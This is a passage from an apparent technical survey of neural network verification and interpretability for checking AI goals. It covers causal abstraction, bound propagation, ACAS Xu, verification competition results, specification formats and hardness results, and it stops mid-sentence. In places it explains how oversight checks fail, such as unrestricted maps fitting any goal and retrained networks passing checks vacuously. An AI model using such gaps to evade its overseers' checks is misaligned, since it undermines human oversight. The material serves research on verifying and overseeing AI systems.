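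SpecTRA divides the possible situations into boxes, such as "4 to 5 seconds of video in store and a last download of 3 to 4 seconds". It keeps the boxes in which both algorithms have made enough choices, and records every rate that either chose there. It discards any box in which all six rates occur, because a rule allowing every rate would be useless. It then merges neighbouring boxes with similar choices into larger ones, each of which becomes a rule. One of the 30 resulting rules allows only the two lowest rates when the player has little video in store and the last three downloads were slow.

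The researchers checked the rules on three sizes of Pensieve. For the small network, the verifier proved 5 rules and found counterexamples to 20. The counts were 2 and 22 for the middle network, and 1 and 28 for the large one. The remaining checks ran out of time. In recorded streaming sessions, the same networks had complied in 96% to 99% of the situations the rules covered, so ordinary testing would have made them look much safer. An attack on the large network found a case in which the player had only one piece of video left after a slow download. Pensieve chose the highest rate, which could make the video stall, while one older algorithm would have chosen the lowest.

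But the older algorithms break the rules too. One of the two streaming algorithms did so in 13% of the covered observations, and an algorithm for controlling internet traffic broke the corresponding rule in up to 25%. A rule covers a whole box, including situations where nobody had observed the older algorithms. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore present the rules as guidance rather than strict requirements. A violation may be a fault or an improvement, as with any reference system.

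Where no trusted program exists, rules can come from labelled data. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the inputs so that each final box contains mostly similar outputs. For predicting the speed of a mobile connection, its rules covered almost all the test data but were correct for only about 72% of the covered points. Rules written by people were correct for about 90% of the points they covered, but they covered less than half of the data.

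Jin and colleagues also give each rule a statistical certificate. With 50,000 samples, they can say with 95% confidence that a rule's true accuracy is at most 0.55 percentage points below its measured accuracy. But this measure counts every sample outside a rule's box as correct. A rule would be 99% accurate if its box contained 1% of the samples and it was wrong about all of them. In a task with 4,096 inputs, every rule met its certificate, yet the rules were right about only 43% of the points they covered.

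Both methods use rules about the network's inputs and outputs. This makes the rules portable, so Chaudhary and colleagues could run the same 30 rules on three different networks. It also limits the methods to tasks such as streaming, where people already understand what the inputs mean. No older algorithm can supply trusted rules for "the operator's instruction", and ranges of pixel values would not define "pedestrian".

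### Causal abstraction

A claim about goals may need terms for what happens inside the network. The delivery robot that ends its shift at a charging point beside the exit may be looking for the charging point or the exit. To tell which, an inspector would look for the robot's estimate of the distance to the charging point and check whether the robot uses it. Causal abstraction formally defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes what a network computes.

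Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine this relation in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. One of their tasks has an input with four parts, a, b, c and d. The correct answer is "true" if the statements "a = b" and "c = d" are both true or both false, and "false" otherwise. The test of an algorithm has three steps:

1. The researcher writes down the algorithm and its inner variables. Here the first variable, v, records whether a = b, and the second, w, records whether c = d. The algorithm answers "true" if v and w are the same.
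2. The researcher chooses an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses the activations of a layer as a new list of numbers. Some of these numbers stand for v, others stand for w, and the rest stand for nothing in the algorithm.
3. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the numbers for v from one run into the other, converts the result back into activations and lets the network finish. The network's answer should match what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

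Suppose that the first input is (5, 5, 2, 3) and the second is (4, 7, 6, 6).

| Run | v | w | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | true | false | false |
| Second input | false | true | false |
| First input with v from the second | false | false | true |

Neither input leads to "true" by itself. If the network answers "true" after the swap, that is evidence that the copied numbers function as v. A correlation between those numbers and v would be weaker evidence, because a network can contain a quantity that has no effect on its output. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's, a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

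The map normally comes from training as well. A search program adjusts it until the swaps match the algorithm as often as possible, and the researcher then measures how often they match on other inputs. The researcher also chooses how much freedom to give the search. The simplest map uses the units as they are, so v must correspond to particular units. A linear map allows v to lie along a direction that combines many units. A non-linear map can be another neural network with any number of layers.

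### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that the relation becomes trivial if the map can be anything at all. Their theorem takes any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it too, and shows that some map makes the algorithm a perfect description of the network under swaps of the kind just described. It needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as sentences and digital images do.
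- Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears on the way.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the map itself can compute the algorithm. The activations identify the input uniquely, so a complicated enough map can assign to each input the values that the algorithm's variables would have. After a swap, some activations in the layer lead to the answer the algorithm would give, and the map can convert the swapped numbers into those activations.

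The assumptions are not very restrictive. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost surely satisfy the assumption about different inputs when their weights are random and the arithmetic is exact. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, though it seems to hold for language models in practice. Under the last assumption, the theorem matches a chess program only to other ways of playing the same moves.

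That is still a problem for identifying goals. In the familiar buildings, "go to the charging point" and "go to the exit" are two algorithms with the same output. If the assumptions hold, the robot's network implements both equally perfectly, each under a different map.

The experiments suggest that the problem is also practical. For the task with four parts, the researchers trained small three-layer networks. Linear maps scored lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that v and w are hard to find there. Non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The most complex map scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. The theorem does not cover that case, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

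A second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models read a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and had to supply the recipient's name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned to do this. Yet before any training, non-linear maps perfectly matched a simple algorithm for the task to models of every size. After training, the scores were lower for the two smallest models. However, one algorithm, which copies the first part of the four-part input and computes the answer directly from the copy, scored near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a non-linear map that was too small, not to a limit on the theorem.

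### Restricting the map and testing it on new data

One reply is to allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions among their activations. In the largest Pythia model, the linear score rose roughly in step with the model's ability and approached 100% only at the end of training, as it should if the test is meaningful. But the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself. Other research has found concepts that networks do not store linearly, and a linear test could miss a goal that depends on one of them. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for these models but admit that they can't justify it formally.

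Another reply is to require that a map work on data not used to find it. The theorem establishes only that a perfect map exists. It gives no reason to think that a search can find the map from a limited number of examples, or that the map will work on new ones. When the researchers found the map with one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. Their maps had worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, so ordinary held-out data is too easy a test. For the robot, the new data should include buildings where the exit and the charging point are far apart.

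Researchers could also report how complex a map had to be to reach a given score. An earlier debate about probes, small models that predict a concept from a network's activations, produced several such measures. Probes can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the network, and researchers never agreed on how much complexity to allow.

So the claim "this network implements goal G" is incomplete until someone specifies which maps are allowed. A more useful claim would compare G with a rival goal, using equally simple maps and swaps for which the two goals predict different actions. If G predicts the results much better in unfamiliar buildings, that is evidence for G, but it comes from a sample of swaps, whereas a verifier's proof covers every input in a set. Researchers try to close that gap by building proofs from explanations of a network's internals.

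### When retraining changes what the terms refer to

A definition that works for one network may fail for its successor, even when the two behave identically. For example, the network described earlier computes the distance between x and y with two units, max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x). In this network, "x is greater than y" corresponds to the first unit being active and the second inactive. A developer could verify that the output is x − y whenever this pattern holds.

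Suppose retraining produces the same network with the two units in the opposite order. The pattern now matches the cases where y is greater than x, so the check fails even though no output has changed.

Retraining might instead produce the three units max(0, x), max(0, y) and max(0, x − y), with an output of twice the third plus the second minus the first. For x and y between 0 and 1, this also gives the distance. The old pattern now holds only when y is 0 and x is not. The property is true again, so the check passes, but it covers almost none of the cases it used to. This is the more dangerous failure because a developer who looked only at the verdict would see nothing wrong.

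The developer could find new patterns by running the old labelled images through the new network. That restores the check, but the two proofs are then about different conditions, connected only by the images. A specification network such as g avoids the problem as long as the successor takes the same kind of input. A successor with an infrared camera would need a new g, and someone would have to judge whether "pedestrian" has the same meaning for the new detector as for the old one.

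Peter de Blanc gave an early formal statement of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He considered an agent that predicts the results of its actions with a model of the world, called its ontology, and has a utility function that assigns numbers to the states in that model. If the agent switches to a better model, the utility function may no longer be defined, because it applied to the old model's states. De Blanc proposed looking for a translation between the old and new states that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible, so that the agent can carry its utilities over to the new model.

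For example, a robot's old model might have two states, "docked" and "away". It assigns utility only to "docked" and predicts that a docked robot gains charge. A better model distinguishes "plugged in" from "parked beside the dock without power". Only a plugged-in robot gains charge, so matching states by their predictions assigns the old utility to "plugged in". This is right if the owners cared about the battery. If they wanted the robot off the pavement, parking beside the dock would have been just as good, and neither model's predictions show which they wanted.

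De Blanc's method also starts from two models whose states someone can list. For trained networks, a developer would first have to find the states among the activations of both the predecessor and the successor, using an alignment map for each. If the maps are unrestricted and both networks solve the same task, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies to both, so the developer could match them to the same goal whether or not the goal had changed.

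## Checking one fixed network against a property

Once every term in a property refers to numbers in the network, checking the property means determining mathematically whether any allowed input breaks it. Verifiers can already do this for some networks that advise aircraft or classify photographs. Their methods explain why those networks were manageable and others are not.

### A network small enough to check by hand

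The earlier network that computes the distance between two numbers takes inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the other computes h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output is h₁ + h₂. The property to check is that the output is at most 1.5. This is clearly true because two numbers between 0 and 1 are never more than 1 apart, but a verifier has only the weights to work with.

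Testing inputs one by one can't prove the property because the set contains infinitely many. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed for any input in the set. The simplest version keeps only a range for each value, as did the crude verifier that failed on the repaired cash machine.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 | 1 |
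| x₂ − x₁ | −1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 0 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 2 |

These limits are correct but useless here, because the upper limit of 2 is more than 1.5. The output could reach 2 only if both hidden units were at 1, which is impossible because x₁ would have to be both 1 above x₂ and 1 below it. The ranges don't reflect that both units depend on the difference between x₁ and x₂. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* calls such errors "stupid mistakes", but adds that methods like this work well in practice.

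The verifier can recover by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 1, and x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 0. So h₁ is at most 1, h₂ is exactly 0, and the output is at most 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, the same argument works with the units swapped. The two cases cover every input, so together they prove the property.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier computes bounds, and if they don't prove the property, it splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part. It discards the parts where the bounds prove the property and splits the others again. It usually also tries concrete inputs, because one counterexample ends the search. With units like these, the search must finish eventually, because once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function and easy to check.

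Splitting can take a very long time, because each undecided unit can double the number of cases. Ten units can lead to 1,024 cases, and 300 units to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The number is often far smaller in practice. In the example, one split settled both units, because the second must be inactive whenever the first is active. Bounds may also show that a unit never changes state for the inputs in question, so it needs no split. But the general problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

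### Better bounds and fewer cases

Verifiers can avoid many splits by recording how each quantity depends on the inputs. Let z = x₁ − x₂, which lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, and h₂ likewise never rises above (1 − z)/2. The output is therefore at most (z + 1)/2 + (1 − z)/2. The z terms cancel and leave 1, which proves the property without any split.

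Bounding each unit with lines is not always enough to prove a true property. Suppose another network outputs max(0, z) − max(0, z − 0.5), with z in the same range. The output never exceeds 0.5. To show this, the verifier needs a line above the first unit and a line below the second. The lower line can be α(z − 0.5) for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the best choice, α = 0.5, gives a limit of 0.75. To prove that the output is at most 0.6, the verifier would have to split the range at z = 0. When z is below zero, both units are inactive and the output is 0. When z is above zero, the first unit equals z exactly, and α = 1 gives a limit of 0.5.

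In outline, the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically, splits the problem when the resulting bounds are too weak, and runs on graphics processors.

Other verifiers describe the possible values with different shapes. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) compares boxes, the simple ranges in the table, with zonotopes and restricted polyhedra. A zonotope expresses each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, so it preserves dependencies such as the one between x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. More precise shapes usually take longer to compute but leave fewer cases to split.

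### ACAS Xu

The oldest benchmark for neural network verification comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a new verifier on a neural-network prototype of this system. They reported that the verifier could handle networks ten times larger than existing methods could.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample and initially ignores the connection between a unit's input and its output. In the two-unit example, it might start with x₁ = x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1. The output is then 2, which would break the property, but h₁ and h₂ should both be max(0, 0) = 0. Reluplex tries to repair such inconsistencies and splits a unit into cases only when it has to. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that Reluplex can often ignore many of the units' either-or conditions altogether. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical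 Deep Networks* (2018), those conditions make the number of cases grow exponentially.

The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network's five inputs give the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), angles and speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

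*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes Property 3, which forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. To state this formally, an engineer gives a range for each of the five inputs and requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine such properties, and the annual verification competition now uses ten.

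The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition used the same networks and gave each verifier 116 seconds per check. Its 186 checks covered four properties on all 45 networks and six more properties on one network each. Three verifiers settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so in about a quarter of the checks the network violated its specification.

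These networks were unusually easy to write specifications for, partly because every input was already a physical quantity. With only five inputs, a property could cover a large region of possible encounters instead of the neighbourhood of one example. Engineers also already understood the networks' job well enough to write rules for it.

Even so, Property 3 is a weak requirement. It excludes only one of the five outputs, so a network that advised a turn into the intruder's path would satisfy it. It also concerns a single moment. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move, which a check of the network alone does not cover.

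### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence about what verifiers can do. Its results include thirteen verifiers, up from seven in the previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

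An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect result, and gets 0 if it runs out of time or returns "unknown". The organisers then scale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100, which stops a benchmark with many instances from dominating the total.

The main track had 3,373 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and PyRAT came third with 2,679.

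The SuperSimple entry searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation, without ever splitting into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. So simple tools were often enough to find faults, but most of the proofs needed stronger methods.

The 93.8% figure depends on which instances were included, so it is not the chance that a verifier will settle a question about an arbitrary network. Nearly a third of the instances came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. The winner solved all of those instances and about 91% of the rest. Several image benchmarks were harder because their proposers had removed properties that simple bound propagation could already prove. One set deliberately included properties that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances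 in that set.

Those 60 came from image classifiers whose training was designed to make proofs easier. One such network classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but a verifier could prove only 66.0% to be both correct and safe against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

### Large networks and narrow properties

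The number of parameters is a poor guide to how impressive a proof is. The following results are all for α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What may vary | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Distance, angles and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel of one image, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The pixels of one image, slightly | 160 of 200 |
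| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to all pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |

VGG16, an image classifier, has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet the verifier solved every instance. Each property was about one photograph, and some allowed only a single pixel to change. The outputs of most units can barely change under such a small change to the image, so the verifier has few cases to split. Such a proof does not cover the network's behaviour on other photographs, whereas an ACAS Xu property covers a whole class of encounters.

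The vision transformers were harder to verify than VGG16, though they are about 2,000 times smaller. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of test images correctly. Transformers multiply together values computed from the input and use several kinds of curved functions, so verifiers can't divide them into a few linear pieces. The benchmark's proposers had to shrink the networks and replace one standard component to make verification feasible. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than the winner. That result needs confirmation, because the proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues say the benchmark may therefore fail to expose false proofs. ACT also gave ten incorrect results elsewhere.

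Networks that behave identically can also differ in how hard they are to check, so a successor could be harder to verify than its predecessor even if its behavior is unchanged. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its units can be either active or inactive. The two leading verifiers still solved all 120 instances, while SuperSimple solved 52.

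Most of the image benchmarks concern robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged. Others ask for something closer to doing a job well:

- A network that estimates the size of database results must give a larger estimate for a larger input.
- A network that plans the flow of electricity must not violate the limits of the power grid by more than a set amount.
- For a set of simulated control tasks, a safety certificate must hold in every state within fixed limits. One condition is that a system that starts in the certified region stays there.

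The control tasks matter most for a claim about goals because the network under test includes a model of how the system moves, so a proof can cover what happens over time and not just one output. But these systems have only two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN proved the properties for 6 of the 12 networks and found counterexamples for the other 6. In a similar benchmark on the stability of a simulated drone, the model of the drone's motion is a small network trained to imitate its physics, and the proof doesn't cover any error in that imitation.

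### What verifiers have proved about language

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a network that generates text. The closest is safeNLP, which covers two tasks for chatbots: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and recognising medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden units then classifies. The verifier checks only this small network.

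Each property in the benchmark is built from variants of a sentence with the same meaning, such as versions with changed letters or words. Each variant is represented as a point in 30 dimensions, and the property covers the smallest box that contains all the variants. The verifier must prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The two leading verifiers proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

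A proof here covers only the points in the box, and another phrasing of the same question may fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. Many points in the box probably correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may never occur in a conversation. Even a perfect classifier would only detect the question, and the chatbot could still answer it untruthfully.

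Verification methods also exist for language networks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes methods that certify robustness for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, and a method called DeepT for transformers. A certificate from POPQORN, one of the methods for recurrent networks, proves that for all inputs within a certain distance of the original, the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label. This proof covers only the label given to one text and its close neighbours.

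*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to text from language models, using a temporal logic with probabilities. Ladner and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, that works towards bounds for large GPT models. Neither the survey nor the competition includes a proof that a modern chatbot has a general trait such as honesty.

The difference in size is part of the problem. One of the Pythia models in the causal abstraction experiments has 410 million weights, over 5,000 times as many as the competition's vision transformers, and it is a small language model by current standards. But the VGG16 case suggests that a bigger verifier alone wouldn't be enough. Someone would still have to state a property that covers a useful range of conversations, and a wide range makes bounds much weaker.

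### What the specification language can state

Verifiers need a common format for properties. The competition uses VNN-LIB, whose first version could refer to only one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a successor with precise rules for what each query means.

A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample. For the two-unit network, the query would require x₁ and x₂ to lie between 0 and 1 and the output to be greater than 1.5. If the verifier shows that no input satisfies all these conditions, it has proved the original property.

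The new version allows several networks in one query. To check a driving network against a stop-sign detector, as Xie and colleagues did, an engineer can declare both networks, require their input images to match, and ask for an image on which the detector outputs "yes" and the driving network does not output "decelerate". Previously, developers had to merge the networks into one file, so the file they verified was not one they deployed. The format can also mark two networks as having the same structure but different weights, as after retraining, which lets a verifier reuse its work.

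Queries can also refer to hidden layers, which makes it possible to express conditions like the activation patterns of Geng and colleagues. However, a query identifies a hidden layer by its name in the network's file. Roy and colleagues deliberately made queries about inputs and outputs independent of such names, so that developers could reorganise a network without rewriting its specification. A query about a hidden layer may need rewriting after such a change, and retraining can also change what the query means.

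A network can now have several inputs, such as an image and a separate list of facts about it, each with its own shape and number type. Declaring the type makes clear whether a value is a whole number or a decimal with limited precision.

Developers adopted the new format quickly. Every benchmark in the main track had a version in the new format, and four of the six in the extended track used only that format. One of those four tested ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, which requires comparing a network's outputs on two related inputs. Four verifiers found counterexamples in all 50 instances.

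VNN-LIB 2.0 still limits how a goal can be written. Its conditions are comparisons between numbers, combined with "and" and "or", and a query only tests whether some input satisfies them all. It has no operators for "always" or "eventually", so to express "every ordered parcel eventually arrives", an engineer would have to build the steps and the environment into the networks. The format also doesn't help with the earlier problem of deciding which numbers stand for "pedestrian" or "harm".

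### Exact arithmetic and the network that runs

A proof about a network that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed version, because computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest.

Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and then subtracts 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic, an input of 1 gives an output of 1. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000 and the output is 0. A verifier using exact arithmetic would correctly prove that the output is at least 0.5 for this input, yet the running network would break the property. If the computer combined the two constants before adding the input, the output would be 1, so the result also depends on the order of operations.

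Trained networks rarely contain anything this extreme, but small rounding errors matter when an output is close to a limit. Forbidding verifiers that ignore rounding would exclude many existing ones, so Roy and colleagues include a number type called "real" in their format. A user who chooses it lets the verifier reason in exact arithmetic and accepts that a proof may not hold for the network as it runs.

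Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs violated the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the two-unit example, the property "output at most 1" is true. But if the rules allow an input error of 0.0001, a verifier could return the counterexample x₁ = 1.00005 and x₂ = 0, which gives an output of 1.00005.

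The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software and check the output. There are then three possible results:

- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any verifier that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the counterexample earns full points but doesn't count against a claimed proof.
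- Otherwise, the counterexample is incorrect.

x₁ = 1.00005 no longer qualifies, because it is outside the allowed range. But x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would still earn full points against "output at most 1", since an output of exactly 1 is close enough to count as a violation. A verifier that proved the property would also earn full points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and accept that borderline cases may change with the software or hardware. A developer who wants a proof about the deployed network could avoid some of this trouble by leaving a margin, for example by proving "at most 1.4" when the requirement is 1.5. The margin helps only if it is larger than the rounding error, so someone must also bound that error.

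### Whether to believe a claimed proof

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. In the competition, such a claim normally stands unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample. A false claim could therefore go unnoticed on a problem that is too hard for the other verifiers.

One entry, SobolBox, tests many inputs and may report a proof if the outputs it has seen stay within the limits. Its developer describes this method as unsound. SobolBox still got full marks on two benchmarks, with 79 claimed proofs between them. Those answers matched the ones from sound methods, but no one could have told from the marks alone that its method was unsound.

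Two benchmarks test verifiers more directly. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and SoundnessBench hides counterexamples that the usual searches are unlikely to find. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate gave 955. Agate's developer attributed its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

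A better remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require verifiers to output their proofs in a form that a separate program can check. The checker could be much simpler than the verifier, so there would be less code to trust. This would be useful for programs such as Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck had no incorrect results in the competition, which is evidence but not proof that it is sound.

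## How hard the check is in general

The best verifiers in the 2026 competition could not settle some properties of fairly small networks. A better program might settle those cases, but there are limits on what any program can do across all cases. Computer scientists express these limits by how fast the time or memory needed grows with the size of the problem, here the size of the network and the property.

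### Logic puzzles inside networks

The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a program can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time once someone supplies a solution. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is as hard as any in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for all the others. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that deciding whether a simple property has a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks, whose units compute max(0, z). The problem is in NP because anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network.

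The difficulty comes from satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem, which is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. A small network can encode the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)". Its inputs a and b range from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and it computes these quantities:

- 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), which is 0 if both inputs are false and 1 if either is true.
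- 1 − max(0, a + b − 1), which is 0 if both inputs are true and 1 if either is false.
- A penalty for each input, such as a − max(0, 2a − 1) for a, which is 0 only when the input is exactly 0 or 1.

The output is the sum of the two clause values minus both penalties.

| a | b | "a or b" | "not a or not b" | Penalties | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
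| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output reaches 2 only when the inputs make the formula true, so any counterexample to "the output is always below 2" is a solution to the formula. The size of the network grows in proportion to the length of the formula. A verifier that settled every such property quickly could therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

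### Transformers and very long texts

Some harder classes limit memory instead of time. PSPACE allows memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and EXPSPACE allows memory that grows exponentially. Großmann points out that checking a system against a temporal-logic formula is PSPACE-complete.

Transformers can be harder still to check. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025; published at the International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) considers transformers that answer "yes" or "no" to a text. It proves that determining whether such a transformer answers "yes" to at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. If "yes" marks a violation, this means determining whether a counterexample exists. Determining whether two such transformers give the same answers to all texts is also EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE provably contains problems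 that no polynomial-time program can solve, so the hardness of these two problems doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

The proof uses texts that contain a binary counter, such as "0000a#0001b#0010a#" and so on up to 1111. At each "#", the transformer attends to the previous "#" and checks that the counter has gone up by one. A counter with N digits can number 2^N columns of a grid. The transformer can also find the symbol in the same column of the row above and check that the two symbols fit together. These checks are enough to ensure that it outputs "yes" only if the grid correctly records every step of a computation that uses exponential memory. The shortest such text can have more than 2^(2^N) symbols, which is more than 10^308 for N = 10.

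The theorem covers networks with unique hard attention, in which each attention head uses only the highest-scoring position in the text. Deployed transformers use soft attention, which blends information from many positions. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends the simplification partly on the ground that real transformers often focus on very few positions. But Bergsträßer and colleagues leave soft attention with fixed precision to future work, so their result does not directly cover a deployed chatbot.

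The length of the texts matters more. A deployed language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, its context length, so a text of 10^308 symbols would never fit. If a counterexample must fit in the context, anyone can confirm it by running the network, so the problem is back in NP when measured against the size of the network and the length of the context. Trying every input is still infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens.

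### Rice's theorem

For general computer programs, the check can be undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is true of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that the same is true of every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have it and others lack it.

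No algorithm can tell whether any given chatbot program is safe. Suppose that one could. Given a program M and an input w, a programmer could write a new chatbot that first runs M on w, discards the result and then answers exactly as a known safe chatbot would. If M stops, the new chatbot is safe. If M never stops, the new chatbot never answers anyone. If never answering counts as unsafe, the algorithm could be used to determine whether M stops on w, which Turing proved no algorithm can do for every program and input. If never answering counts as safe, the same argument works with a known unsafe chatbot in place of the safe one.

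Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. It also doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, like the one about the repaired cash machine.

A transformer can carry out any computation that a general computer can, but only with some unlimited resource, such as numerical precision or working text. A deployed network has finitely many weights, stores each number in a fixed number of bits and reads a bounded context. Its possible inputs are therefore finite, and a program could in principle run it on all of them, so Rice's theorem does not apply. The theorem becomes more relevant when a model works in a loop, writing notes to files and reading them back, because the whole system could act as a general computer if its storage were unlimited. Real storage is finite, so the system's behavior is still decidable in principle, but it has far too many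 possible states to search.

### Recent arguments that alignment is unverifiable

Three recent single-author preprints apply these theorems to alignment.

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no verifier can at once be sound, be complete over all possible inputs and finish in polynomial time. The May revision, which has a new title, gives two independent arguments. The first relies on the hardness results above, and its undecidable case does not cover deployed language models because, as Agarwal accepts, they are not equivalent to general computers. The second is that a verifier with limited time can observe only finitely many answers, and two systems that agree on all of those may differ elsewhere. This is correct for a verifier that only asks questions, but a verifier can also read the weights, and the earlier proof about the two-unit network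 covered infinitely many inputs with one split into cases.

The original version, from March, also included an argument that assumed two networks could differ in alignment even if they always gave the same outputs. That assumption is hard to reconcile with another premise, that alignment depends only on what a system computes.

Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output at 0.5 or above throughout a square region. Simple bound propagation proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for larger ones. That result reflects the crude bounds more than any general limit, since better verifiers routinely handle networks with 300 units. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of points, so the property may have been false for the full region.

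Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches the same conclusion about soundness, completeness and speed, in a preprint from June. The argument concerns a system that is as expressive as a general computer and can rewrite itself. For a fixed version of such a system, it combines four results:

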